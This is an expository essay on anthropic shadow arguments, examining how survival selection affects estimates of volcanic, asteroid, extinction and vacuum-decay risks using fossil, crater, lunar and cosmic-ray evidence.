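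The narrow class is also fragile. Suppose every planet has a neighbour like Mars, with one inhabitant in each period and no danger of extinction, and the class contains everyone alive in period two. If the planets with volcanoes are dangerous, the class has 1.5 million people, and a third of them live on those planets. If those planets are safe, the class has 1.9 million people, and 9/19 of them live there. The answer is 19/46 again. As Finnveden notes, Jack and Jill will still agree, provided that they use the same class and it treats them alike. So we get the full shadow only if the class leaves out anyone who would have been there whether the planets were dangerous or safe.

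There is a much better defence for the distant past. In the example, the narrow class leaves out the people of period one for no obvious reason, but there were no people 100 million years ago. If period one has only dinosaurs and people first appear in period two, the class of *all* observers contains nobody from period one. With very many planets that share one unknown risk, ordinary self-sampling then leaves the probability of danger at 1/2 without a special choice of class.

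Brewer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the origin of life, before which nobody could have existed. They imagine a universe with a million suitable sites. Under their rule, Alice's existence is evidence that the chance of observers arising at any one site is not far below one in a million, but it provides almost no evidence about larger chances.

People who follow self-sampling can avoid this shadow by counting dinosaurs as observers, or by supposing that a large population lives somewhere the danger can't reach. Otherwise they have to accept it for ancient risks that every inhabited planet shares. People who follow self-indication don't have to accept it, since they still compare 500,000 survivors with 900,000.

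### Planets with different risks

In the example so far, every planet has had the same risk. That might be right for a danger that comes from the laws of physics, but there is little reason to expect the same risk from volcanoes everywhere, because volcanic activity depends on a planet's size, age and interior. Suppose half of the million planets are dangerous and half are safe, and everyone knows these proportions. In period two, about 250,000 people live on dangerous planets and 450,000 on safe ones. Anyone who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should assign a probability of 5/14 to its being dangerous.

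Self-sampling gives this answer whether the reference class is all observers or only those alive in period two, and self-indication gives it too. There is just one universe to consider, and you are uncertain only about where in it you are, so its population can't favour one hypothesis over another.

Over a longer history the survivors become much more concentrated on safe planets. Start with a million planets that have a 1/2 chance of losing all life in each period and a million that have a 1/10 chance. After ten periods:

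| | Risk of 1/2 per period | Risk of 1/10 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets with life after ten periods | 977 | 348,678 |

About 99.7% of the survivors live on safe planets, so nearly all of them will be right if they estimate their own planet's risk from its long survival. But they will badly underestimate the risk that other planets started with if they assume those planets were like theirs. The average planet began with a 30% risk per period, while the average survivor's planet has a risk of about 10%.

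Alexander had raised a similar question. If 99.9% of planets can't support life, the Earth's history makes planets in general look far more hospitable than they are, so surely it can also make catastrophes look far rarer than they are. Trammell answered that in both cases the Earth's history misleads us only about other planets. The longer life lasts here, the more evidence we have that the Earth is a good place for it, in both climate and volcanic activity, but this doesn't show that most planets are like the Earth.

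Real observers don't know the mix of planets either, but this matters less for their own safety than one might expect. Suppose there are very many planets, and either 90% or 10% of them are dangerous, with equal probability. After ten periods, a survivor's own planet has a 2.5% chance of being dangerous in the first universe and a 0.03% chance in the second. Self-indication favours the safer universe by nearly 9 to 1, while a reference class containing only survivors of ten periods favours neither. Yet both approaches give a low probability that the survivor's own planet is dangerous. It falls from 50% to 0.3% under self-indication and to 1.2% with the narrow class.

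### Too few eruptions, yet the right estimate

Counting people in the same way shows how survivors on violent planets can find too few eruptions in their past, even though survivors should trust their records, as Thomas says.

Suppose a million violent planets each have a 1/2 chance of an eruption per period, and a million calm ones each have a 1/11 chance. As in the Toba example, life survives an eruption one time in ten.

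| After eleven periods | Calm planets (1/11) | Violent planets (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Life has survived | 391,000 | 1,393 |
| Life has survived exactly one eruption | 38,554 | 537 |
| Share of survivors who find exactly one eruption | 10% | 39% |

Survivors on the violent planets find an average of one eruption in eleven periods, although the true chance would normally produce five or six. If they estimate the chance from their own record, they really do understate it by the factor of 5.5. Finding one eruption is also more typical on a violent planet than on a calm one, as the last row shows.

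But a geologist who finds one eruption in eleven periods is far more likely to be on a calm planet, because calm planets have so many more survivors. They outnumber the others with that record by 38,554 to 537, or about 72 to 1. The average true chance among all these geologists' planets is 9.7% per period. The record suggests 9.1%. (The estimate is a little high because a violent planet is the only alternative to a calm one here.)

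The 72 to 1 odds in favor of a calm planet depend on starting with equal numbers of calm and violent planets. If there had been 1,000 violent planets for every calm one, the odds would be about 14 to 1 that geologists with this record were on a violent planet. An outsider would reach the same odds, so the change isn't a correction for survival.

Will Howard, another commenter on Thomas's paper, at first thought that survivors would make bad decisions. He imagined a player who repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, puts it back, and goes extinct if it is red. After many rounds, the player can either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of extinction. Anyone who gets that far has seen only green balls, so they will always choose to draw, even if most of the balls in the jar are red.

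Howard then simulated the game. In the settings he tried, the ordinary Bayesian strategy did best, and he withdrew the objection. He had overlooked how many more players survive when red balls are rare.

The 2010 correction would be right in one version of the eruption case. Suppose that either all two million planets are violent or all are calm, and nobody knows which. Self-indication still favours calm by 72 to 1. But someone whose reference class contains only survivors of eleven periods compares the percentages in the last row and favours violent by about 4 to 1. If the record continued at one eruption per eleven periods for long enough, and any chance of eruption were possible, that person would settle on a chance of 1/2.

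### When an estimate needs correcting for survival

Statisticians face a related problem with epidemics. An outbreak ends for good when nobody is infected, and those that end quickly often leave no record. In *Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms*, Lalovic, Georgiou and Kiss (2026) study how to estimate infection rates from the outbreaks that last. In their model, people can catch a disease from one infected person or from several acting together, and the researcher sees only the total number of cases rise and fall.

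One study simulated outbreaks in a population of 100, with ten people infected at the start, and selected 200 that lasted until a set time. The usual estimation method gave results that were visibly wrong on average, and knowing how each person had caught the disease didn't remove this bias.

The remedy is to allow for the fact that every outbreak in the sample survived. If θ stands for the unknown rates, the likelihood of a surviving outbreak's history becomes

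$$P(\text{history}\mid\text{survived},\theta)=\frac{P(\text{history}\mid\theta)}{P(\text{survived}\mid\theta)}$$

Survival over a fixed period is hard to handle directly, so Lalovic and colleagues replace the outbreak with a similar process that cannot die out. They adjust the infection and recovery rates to push the number of infected people away from zero, and the last infected person never recovers. They prove that estimates based on this process converge to the true rates as the observation period grows.

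The correction matters only if the chance of survival varies with the rates being considered. According to the paper, when a disease spreads easily and the period is not too long, almost every outbreak may survive. The denominator is then close to 1, so dividing by it changes very little.

For eruptions, dividing by the chance of survival turns an observed frequency of 1/11 into an estimate of 1/2. If all the geologists in the last table who found one eruption made that correction, 537 of them would be right and 38,554 would be wrong. The correction would still remove the bias on each kind of planet over a long enough history, but that does little to help a geologist work out which kind of planet this is.

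Correcting for survival makes sense with epidemics when a researcher goes looking for a long outbreak. Like David with his centenarians, the researcher will probably find one whether or not the disease spreads easily. If the researcher had instead followed a random outbreak from its first day, a Bayesian should count its survival as evidence of how easily the disease spreads.

A traveller who visited 1,000 surviving planets of each kind from the last table would be in the epidemiologist's position. About 386 of the violent planets and 99 of the calm ones would have had exactly one eruption, so a planet in this sample with that record would probably be violent. The traveller chose equal numbers of each kind, although calm survivors are really about 280 times as common. Nobody chose the Earth that way, so anyone who wants to apply the same correction here needs a principle, such as the narrow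 reference class, to give the two kinds equal weight.

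## What the fossil and crater records can show

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, uses the length of time humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. We can't estimate this risk by counting past human extinctions, and adding up the known hazards would leave out any that scientists haven't discovered. The length of time humans have survived reflects every natural hazard, known or unknown.

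They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of lasting at least t years is then

$$P(\text{lasts } t \text{ years} \mid \mu) = e^{-\mu t}$$

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting that long. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. An earlier starting date gives tighter limits:

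| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long | Annual risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

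Moving the starting date back also changes what counts as extinction. *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals both died out during those 2 million years, so the bottom row gives an upper limit on the risk of losing the whole genus. The risk to a single species could be higher.

The one-in-a-million figure is a *relative likelihood*. Surviving for 200,000 years is a million times less probable at an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 than at 1 in 100 million, the lowest risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider, at which survival would be almost certain. The probability that the risk is as high as 1 in 14,000 also depends on the prior, so it isn't necessarily one in a million. Someone who had thought the higher risk was a million times more probable than the lower one would now think them equally probable.

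Few people hold such a lopsided prior, so the 1 in 14,000 limit is hard to reject. The prior matters more for the 1 in 87,000 limit. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 10% chance that the risk is above that limit. If every tenfold range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100 was equally likely, the chance is about 0.6%.

### Waiting for someone to count the years

A new species can't date its own fossils. If it always took humans a very long time to develop science, then any human scientists would find a long history behind them, even if most such species died young. To test how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a waiting time before a species can study its own past, and recalculated the likelihoods on the assumption that the species got that far. They tried four models of the wait:

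- A single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, is equally likely to happen in any year.
- A single chance event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several chance events have to happen one after another.
- The wait is always exactly the same length.

If the wait is usually short, the limits barely change under any of these models. The more worrying possibility is that it is usually much longer than 200,000 years. Suppose a single chance event normally takes billions of years. Hardly any species will produce scientists before it dies out, and a species that lasts twice as long has twice the chance. Species with scientists are then a length-biased sample, like the long gaps between buses in which passengers tend to arrive. The chance that such a species lasts at least t years becomes

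$$(1+\mu t)\,e^{-\mu t}$$

Selection multiplies the probability of survival by only 1 + μt, which is about 15 at a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year. But the exponential falls so steeply that a slightly higher risk, 1 in 12,000, brings that probability back down to one in a million. The weaker limit moves from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, which is less than a factor of 2.

The limits hold up because a high extinction rate leaves little time for the event to happen. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and the event typically takes a million. In the few species where it happens before extinction, it will take about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists will find a short history. Our history is long, which is still hard to explain if the extinction rate is high.

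Requiring several slow events in a row weakens the limits further, since a species has to last through all of them:

| Slow chance events required | Annual risk with relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Annual risk with relative likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 10 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

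Even ten events raise the stricter limit by only a factor of 2.5.

A fixed wait is much more damaging. If it always takes τ years to produce scientists, the likelihood is

$$e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$$

and only the years after τ count. With a wait of 190,000 years, the remaining 10,000 can show only that the annual risk is probably no higher than about 1 in 720, by the one in a million standard. With a wait of 200,000 years the likelihood is 1 for every rate, and the record says nothing.

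Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed wait implausible. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e<sup>−20</sup>, or about 1 in 500 million (they give it as 1 in 200 million). If we allow that humans might have been that lucky, we should also allow that science might have developed unusually early. A fixed wait makes this impossible, and even odds as low as 1 in 200 million seem overconfident. A long series of chance events has the same problem. To make a 200,000-year history typical at the 1 in 14,000 limit, they needed 16 events in a row. The chance that scientists would appear within 10,000 years was then less than one in a trillion.

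Archaeology also suggests that human development didn't follow a rigid timetable. Symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of similar behaviour in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, so some groups may have been more than 100,000 years ahead of others. This is only indirect evidence, because those early groups didn't go on to invent writing or science any sooner.

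### Taking the correction back out

Thomas thinks the original limits never needed correcting. The corrected likelihood takes for granted that humans became able to study their past, and asks what the 200,000 years add to that. But getting that far was itself more probable if the extinction rate was low. If the single chance event happens at a rate θ per year, for example, the probability that it comes before extinction is

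$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+\mu}$$

which falls as μ rises. The correction divides by this probability and so throws away the evidence it contains. It also assumes only that scientists appear at some point in the species' history, although we know that they already have.

Thomas puts everything back in. Let T be the lifespan of the species, S the time it takes to produce scientists, and t its present age. The likelihood of what we actually know is

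$$P(T \ge t \ge S \mid \mu) = P(S \le t \mid T \ge t)\times P(T \ge t \mid \mu) = F_S(t)\times e^{-\mu t}$$

Here F<sub>S</sub>(t) is the chance that a species surviving to age t has produced scientists by then. Natural disasters are assumed not to affect how quickly a surviving species develops, so this chance is the same for every value of μ. It multiplies all the likelihoods equally and cancels out. The limits go back to 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 in all four models, including the one with a fixed wait.

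Our survival for 200,000 years is evidence of a low extinction risk even if scientists always take that long to appear. Suppose a billion humanlike species face an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 and another billion face a risk of 1 in a million. After 200,000 years, when the first scientists appear, about 2 species are left in the first group and 819 million in the second. Every scientist finds a 200,000-year history, but nearly all of them live in the low-risk group.

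As with eruptions, someone could keep the correction by limiting the reference class to observers at our stage and assuming that a great many planets are inhabited. Even then, the choice of reference class makes little difference to the 2019 results unless the wait was close to fixed. With a single chance event, the risk estimates with and without the correction are both small and differ by less than a factor of 2.

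### Other mammals and other humans

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with extinction rates for other species, whose survival has little to do with whether humans exist to study the risk. The highest estimate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000. Other estimates from fossils are several times lower. All are well below the 1 in 87,000 limit, but the highest is above the 1 in 870,000 limit from the record of *Homo*. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

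Other human species didn't die out especially quickly. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median span for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after allowing for gaps in the fossil record. If *Homo sapiens* had survived 200,000 very dangerous years by luck, most of its relatives should have died out much sooner.

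These comparisons are good evidence about ordinary extinctions, in which one species dies out and others survive, but weaker evidence about omnicidal events. A catastrophe that killed every mammal at some point in the last 100 million years would have killed our ancestors too, so no humans would exist to find it in the fossil record. Comparisons for omnicidal events therefore have to come from somewhere other than life on Earth.

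### The empty corner

Craters are more direct evidence of a particular hazard. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the size of each crater in the Earth Impact Database against its age. They argued that the anthropic shadow should hide impacts that were both large and recent, and that part of the plot looked empty, with the one clear exception of Chicxulub in Mexico, the crater from the end of the age of dinosaurs. They described the plot only as a "possible illustration" of the effect.

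Readers of a forum discussion, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, were not convinced. One commenter pointed out that the contrast depended heavily on two enormous craters in the older half of the plot. The commenter then redrew the plot using a database another reader had supplied. The new version had a crater in the supposedly empty corner and, if anything, more medium-sized craters in recent times, possibly because newer craters are better recorded. It also showed a slight downward trend in crater size since Chicxulub, but this came mostly from the three biggest craters. The plot showed no visible trend over the last 3 million years, though few large impacts would be expected in so short a time.

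The replotting also showed how easily such a pattern can appear by accident. The database lists one crater in India as between 1,700 and 2,100 million years old, but stripping out the punctuation turned this into 17 million million years. It also turned a crater width of "6-13" kilometres into 613 kilometres. Another reader pointed out the impossible age, and the commenter then found the oversized crater and corrected both.

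An earlier set of the commenter's plots used a logarithmic scale for time, and someone else explained that this produces a downward slope even when impacts are random. Suppose a crater at least 10 kilometres wide forms every 2 million years on average. There will probably be none in the last million years, four or five between 1 and 10 million years ago, and hundreds between 100 million and a billion years ago. The second and third of these periods take up the same space on a logarithmic axis, so large craters seem to become rarer towards the present. Ćirković and colleagues used an ordinary time axis, which avoids this problem.

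Erosion creates a similar slope on any axis. It removes small craters faster than large ones, so the oldest craters still visible tend to be very large. *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets* (Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Sudbury in Canada and Vredefort in South Africa, which are about 1.85 and 2.02 billion years old. Both were more than 130 kilometres wide and deep enough to survive, though heavily eroded, while nearly all the smaller craters of similar age have disappeared.

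Undiscovered craters are probably a smaller problem. According to Physics Today's *Official count puts Earth’s number of large impact craters at just 128* (2015), two geologists in Freiburg compared impact rates with erosion rates and concluded that no craters wider than 6 kilometres were left to find at the surface. Their conclusion doesn't cover craters that have been buried or worn away.

### How many craters should there be?

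An empty corner means little without an estimate of how many craters should be in it. Astronomers can now estimate this from asteroid orbits, without using the Earth's craters. In *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) simulated the orbits of 42,721 known asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide for a billion years, using three copies of each asteroid that differed in how sunlight gradually shifted their orbits. From the number that hit the simulated Earth, they estimated 16 to 32 impacts per billion years by asteroids wider than 5 kilometres, and 2 to 4 by asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, about the size of the one that made the Chicxulub crater.

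At that rate, the chance of no 10-kilometre impact is between 77% and 88% for the 66 million years since Chicxulub, and over 99% for the last million years. The corner of the plot would therefore probably look empty even if impacts of this size were harmless, so its emptiness is not evidence of a shadow.

*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth, gives similar figures. It combines telescope surveys with infrared measurements, corrects for objects they missed, and estimates that there are about 830 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide. One of these should hit the Earth every 570,000 to 660,000 years. For objects wider than 5 kilometres, it predicts about one impact every 33 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had used an older estimate of one every 6 million years. By the newer estimate, these impacts are more than five times rarer,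 which strengthens their cross-check.

These estimates avoid the selection effect because the number of asteroids in the sky today doesn't depend on whether one wiped out life long ago. Ćirković and colleagues did mention a faint possibility that telescopes had missed a population of large, dark objects that could be detected only from its craters. Infrared surveys make this less likely for asteroids because they detect the heat of dark bodies. Nesvorný and colleagues found that dark asteroids account for about half of the large impacts.

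Comets are harder to count. *The Chicxulub Impactor* (2021) estimates that a comet at least 7 kilometres wide hits the Earth once every 3.8 billion years, but this figure is extrapolated from smaller comets.

The same paper allows a rough test of the shadow. Chicxulub was the largest impact of the last 250 million years, and asteroids of its size should hit about once every 350 million years. We would therefore expect about 0.7 such impacts in 250 million years, and the Earth's record contains one. If selection had hidden most impacts of this size, the record should have fewer craters than expected, but it has no such shortfall. However, this test could hardly have detected a shadow, because there was a 49% chance of finding no such crater even if nothing was hidden.

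### The Moon's copy of the record

Asteroid surveys show how dangerous the sky is now, which is what matters for predicting impacts. To find out whether the Earth's *past* is missing anything, we need a second record of the same bombardment. *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history* (2025) turns to the Moon, Mars and Mercury because erosion and plate tectonics have destroyed the Earth's oldest craters. The Moon is the most useful of these, as it travels with the Earth and has no weather. Comparing the two records can help to separate three explanations for a gap:

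| Explanation | Craters missing from the Earth | Does the Moon have a matching gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion and burial | Mostly old or small ones | No |
| Fewer impacts at the time | All sizes from that period | Yes |
| Anthropic shadow | Large, recent ones | No |

In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought scientists couldn't date enough lunar craters for this to work, but several groups have since tried. One method is to count the small craters that have formed on top of a large one, since older surfaces have more of them. Bottke and colleagues estimated ages using such counts from a 2020 study of 59 large craters. They calibrated the method on Copernicus, a crater that Apollo samples date to about 800 million years ago. The method gave an age of 1,510 million years for the crater Aristillus, where rock samples give 1,400 million, and 1,930 million for Autolycus, where samples give 1,940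 million. Both differences are within the margin of error.

Lunar craters can also be dated by temperature. A fresh impact throws out boulders, which stay warm through the lunar night and slowly crumble into soil. In 2019 Sara Mazrouei and colleagues used an orbiting heat sensor to date 111 lunar craters this way, and compared them with 38 craters on Earth that were at least 20 kilometres wide and no more than 650 million years old. As Bottke and colleagues report, the combined records suggest that impacts became about 2.6 times as frequent around 290 million years ago. Both the Earth and the Moon have few large craters from between 290 and 650 million years ago, so the gap in the Earth's record seems to reflect a real lull in impacts, and neither erosion nor a selection effect is needed to explain it.

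This dating method is disputed because it rests on only nine craters whose ages are known independently. In *Number of Near-Earth Objects and Formation of Lunar Craters*, Ipatov, Feoktistova and Svettsov (2020) compared the number of lunar craters found with the number that today's near-Earth objects would have made in 1.1 billion years. Their results are compatible with the increase but don't prove it. If the catalogues have missed many of the smaller craters outside the Moon's dark plains, the cratering rate could have been constant.

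Some large impacts from before 650 million years ago have vanished from the Earth's record for ordinary reasons. Bottke and colleagues find seven large lunar craters that they estimate formed 760 to 820 million years ago, and a cluster of similar ages among glass beads that impacts scattered over the Moon's surface. They trace this burst to the break-up of an asteroid at least 100 kilometres wide. About 20 objects hit the Earth for every one of similar size that hits the Moon, so the Earth must have been hit many times. Bottke and colleagues estimate that the largest object may have rivalled the one that made Chicxulub. Almost no trace of the craters on Earth remains. Between about 720 and 635 million years ago, ice sheets covered much of the planet and probably scraped kilometres of rock from the continents. Life survived the bombardment, so the anthropic shadow can't explain the missing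 craters.

The lunar record is less useful for the larger impacts that matter most to the dispute. By the formula Ipatov and colleagues use, a body only about 1.4 kilometres wide can make a 20-kilometre lunar crater. Our ancestors must have survived hundreds of impacts by bodies of that size, so nobody would expect an anthropic shadow there, and the match between the two records doesn't rule one out for larger bodies. For asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, a rate of 2 to 4 impacts per billion years on the Earth implies only 0.1 to 0.2 on the Moon, so the Moon has probably had none in the last billion years, whether or not the Earth was lucky.

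### Volcanoes have no second record

An outside check would be most useful for supervolcanoes, because nearly all the evidence about them comes from the Earth's own rocks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates of how often an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. One is every 1.1 million years, and the other, from 2018, is every 17,000 years. These differ by a factor of 65, far more than the factor of 5.5 in the Toba example, and both concern eruptions that leave plenty of survivors. For now, disagreement about how to interpret existing deposits is a much bigger source of error than any deposits that selection could have hidden.

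Other animals provide a partial check on how deadly Toba was, because our existence doesn't depend on their survival. If humans had only a 10% chance of surviving the eruption, as in that example, other large primates should have suffered badly too. Genetic evidence shows no sharp population decline at the time for most great apes, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Archaeologists have also found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. A short disaster followed by a quick recovery could have escaped notice, but 10% still looks far too low. With a 90% chance of survival, the example's factor of 5.5 would shrink to about 1.06.

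## Vacuum decay and the safety of particle colliders

Astronomers can check the Earth's craters against the Moon's because an impact on one does not affect the other. No similar check is possible for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread in every direction at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Light from the event would arrive at practically the same moment as the destruction, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive. For the same reason, seeing distant stars still shining adds no evidence beyond the fact that we have survived.

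Physicists think of empty space as full of fields, such as the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. In a vacuum, these fields have settled at a minimum of energy. Our vacuum may not be at the lowest minimum, just as a ball can rest in a hollow partway down a hillside. The ball stays there unless something pushes it over the rim, but a quantum field can also "tunnel" through the barrier unaided. Physicists call a vacuum that is not at the lowest minimum *metastable*.

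The decay would start with a tiny bubble of the lower-energy vacuum. The bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, but its wall costs energy in proportion to its area. If ε is the energy released per unit of volume and σ the cost per unit of area, a bubble of radius R has energy

$$E(R) = 4\pi R^2\sigma - \tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3\varepsilon$$

The energy of a vacuum bubble is highest at radius R = 2σ/ε, where σ is the energy per unit area of the bubble's wall and ε is how much lower the energy density is inside the bubble than outside. A smaller bubble would shrink away, while a larger one would keep growing. Inside the bubble, the particles that make up ordinary matter would have different properties.

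Measurements have not settled whether our vacuum is metastable. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports that under the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, the vacuum is stable only if the top quark's mass is below about 171.5 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV). *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7 GeV, which is too close to the limit to rule out stability. If the vacuum is metastable, the theory predicts that it will last much longer than the age of the universe.

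This prediction comes from particle measurements, not from our survival, so like the asteroid surveys it is free of selection effects. But it assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond any experiment, and physicists disagree about whether it does. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 researchers and received 20 replies. The average probability given that our vacuum is metastable was 45.6%. Seven respondents answered 10% or less, seven answered 70% or more, and six chose 50%, often because they thought nobody could know.

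Stone and colleagues also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the 20 respondents gave this a probability of zero. Four justified that answer by saying that if anything could trigger the decay, it would have happened already.

### Nature's collisions

Piet Hut and Martin Rees gave a careful version of that argument in 1983, when they asked whether a future particle accelerator might set off vacuum decay. Their evidence was cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that cosmic rays hit the Earth's upper atmosphere with collision energies of up to about a million GeV. A collision in space between two of the most energetic cosmic rays can reach 100 billion GeV.

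Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 collisions at that energy or higher had occurred in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us. If any had started a bubble, it would have reached us by now. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was designed for proton collisions at 14,000 GeV, about one seven-millionth of the energy Hut and Rees considered.

Hut extended the argument to heavy nuclei in 1984, and official safety reviews later adopted it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, which was to make about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. They estimated that 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in our past light cone. Very heavy nuclei such as gold are about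 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are rarer by the square of that, which leaves about 10<sup>37</sup>. Dividing the collider's total by nature's gives their limit on the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum:

$$\frac{2\times10^{11}}{10^{37}} = 2\times10^{-26}$$

In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) counted the collisions caused by cosmic rays striking stars and planets. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. Across the whole visible universe, the figure was 10<sup>31</sup>, with another 30 trillion every second. Because the universe still exists, they concluded that these collisions do not produce vacuum bubbles.

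### A comparison and an inference

Ćirković and colleagues say that the argument from Hut and Rees "should provide us no comfort". They think our survival can't show that an event is rare if that event would be so certain to kill us, and they make the same criticism of the LHC review. But they accept that any conceivable accelerator would cause far fewer risky collisions than nature does.

That concession matters more than they suggest, because the comparison of collision numbers doesn't depend on our survival. If 10<sup>37</sup> gold-like collisions have happened over 13.7 billion years, there have been about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> a year on average, compared with RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>. RHIC therefore added about 3 parts in 10<sup>17</sup> to whatever danger such collisions already posed. Natural collisions would have to send a bubble through a typical place about once every nine seconds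 for RHIC to have had even a one in a billion chance of destroying the world over its lifetime.

To get a probability, the reviewers also had to infer from our survival that the natural rate is low. Their limit of 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup> is the risk RHIC would pose if nature's collisions had been expected to start about one bubble in our past. We would then have had a 37% chance (e<sup>−1</sup>) of surviving, so the limit is not very strict even for someone who counts survival as evidence. Requiring at least a 5% chance of survival would triple the limit. Someone who doesn't count survival as evidence can't set any limit in this way, but also has no particular reason to fear colliders more than cosmic rays.

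The comparison works only if natural collisions resemble artificial ones. The debris from a cosmic ray hitting a planet moves fast, while a collider can produce particles that are almost at rest. This difference in speed matters for two other possible disasters, in which a collision creates a tiny black hole or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touches into the same kind of matter. A slow strangelet could stay inside the Earth where a fast one would have escaped or broken up. The difference should matter much less for a vacuum bubble, which would expand at almost the speed of light anyway.

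However, cosmic rays have not produced every kind of collision. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) considers collisions of many particles at once, which are more relevant to starting a bubble than collisions between two. It estimates that no collision of about a thousand cosmic rays has ever occurred at the energies where the Standard Model's vacuum might become unstable. If a machine could produce such collisions, they would have no natural precedent, so neither the comparison with cosmic rays nor our survival would show that the machine was safe. Those energies are around 10 billion GeV, far beyond the LHC's reach.

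### A limit from the Earth's late formation

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom look for a limit on the natural rate that does not rely on our survival. They first separate vacuum decay from disasters that would leave evidence elsewhere. If strangelets or small black holes often consumed planets, some of our neighbours should be gone. At a rate of one such disaster per planet every billion years, the chance that the solar system's other seven planets would all have survived for 4.6 billion years is about 1 in 100 trillion. Old stars provide a similar check, and we could have existed even if many of them had been destroyed.

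Vacuum decay escapes these checks, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose vacuum decay strikes any given place at a constant rate, on average once every τ billion years. The chance that the place lasts until time t after the Big Bang is then e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. For a planet to have observers, its region must survive until the planet forms, at time t<sub>p</sub>, and then for the further time t<sub>o</sub> that observers take to evolve. The probability of this is

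$$e^{-(t_p+t_o)/\tau} = e^{-t_p/\tau}\times e^{-t_o/\tau}$$

If evolution takes equally long on early and late planets, the second factor is the same for both and cancels when we compare them, even if nobody knows how long evolution usually takes. The first factor is larger for early planets. If τ were 1 billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be 60 times as likely to end up with observers as one that formed at 9.1 billion years, when the Earth did.

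So if vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. To work out how unusual the Earth would be, Tegmark and Bostrom took a published model of when habitable planets form, which allows for the gradual build-up of heavy elements and for damage from exploding stars. They multiplied the number of planets formed at each date by e<sup>−t<sub>p</sub>/τ</sup> and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This gave the distribution of formation dates that observers should find for each value of τ:

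| Average time between decays (τ) | Chance that an observer's planet formed as late as the Earth | Confidence that τ is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion years | 5% | 95% |
| 1.6 billion years | 1% | 99% |
| 1.1 billion years | 0.1% | 99.9% |

They concluded that vacuum decay strikes any given place at most about once in a billion years. They expected their assumptions about planet formation and a constant rate of decay to introduce errors of 10% or 20%, but thought the limit would stay roughly the same.

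The limit could be stronger than this. A bubble could start anywhere in our past light cone, and the volume of spacetime in that cone grows roughly as the fourth power of the universe's age. Planets that form late would then be even less likely to have observers than the simple formula implies.

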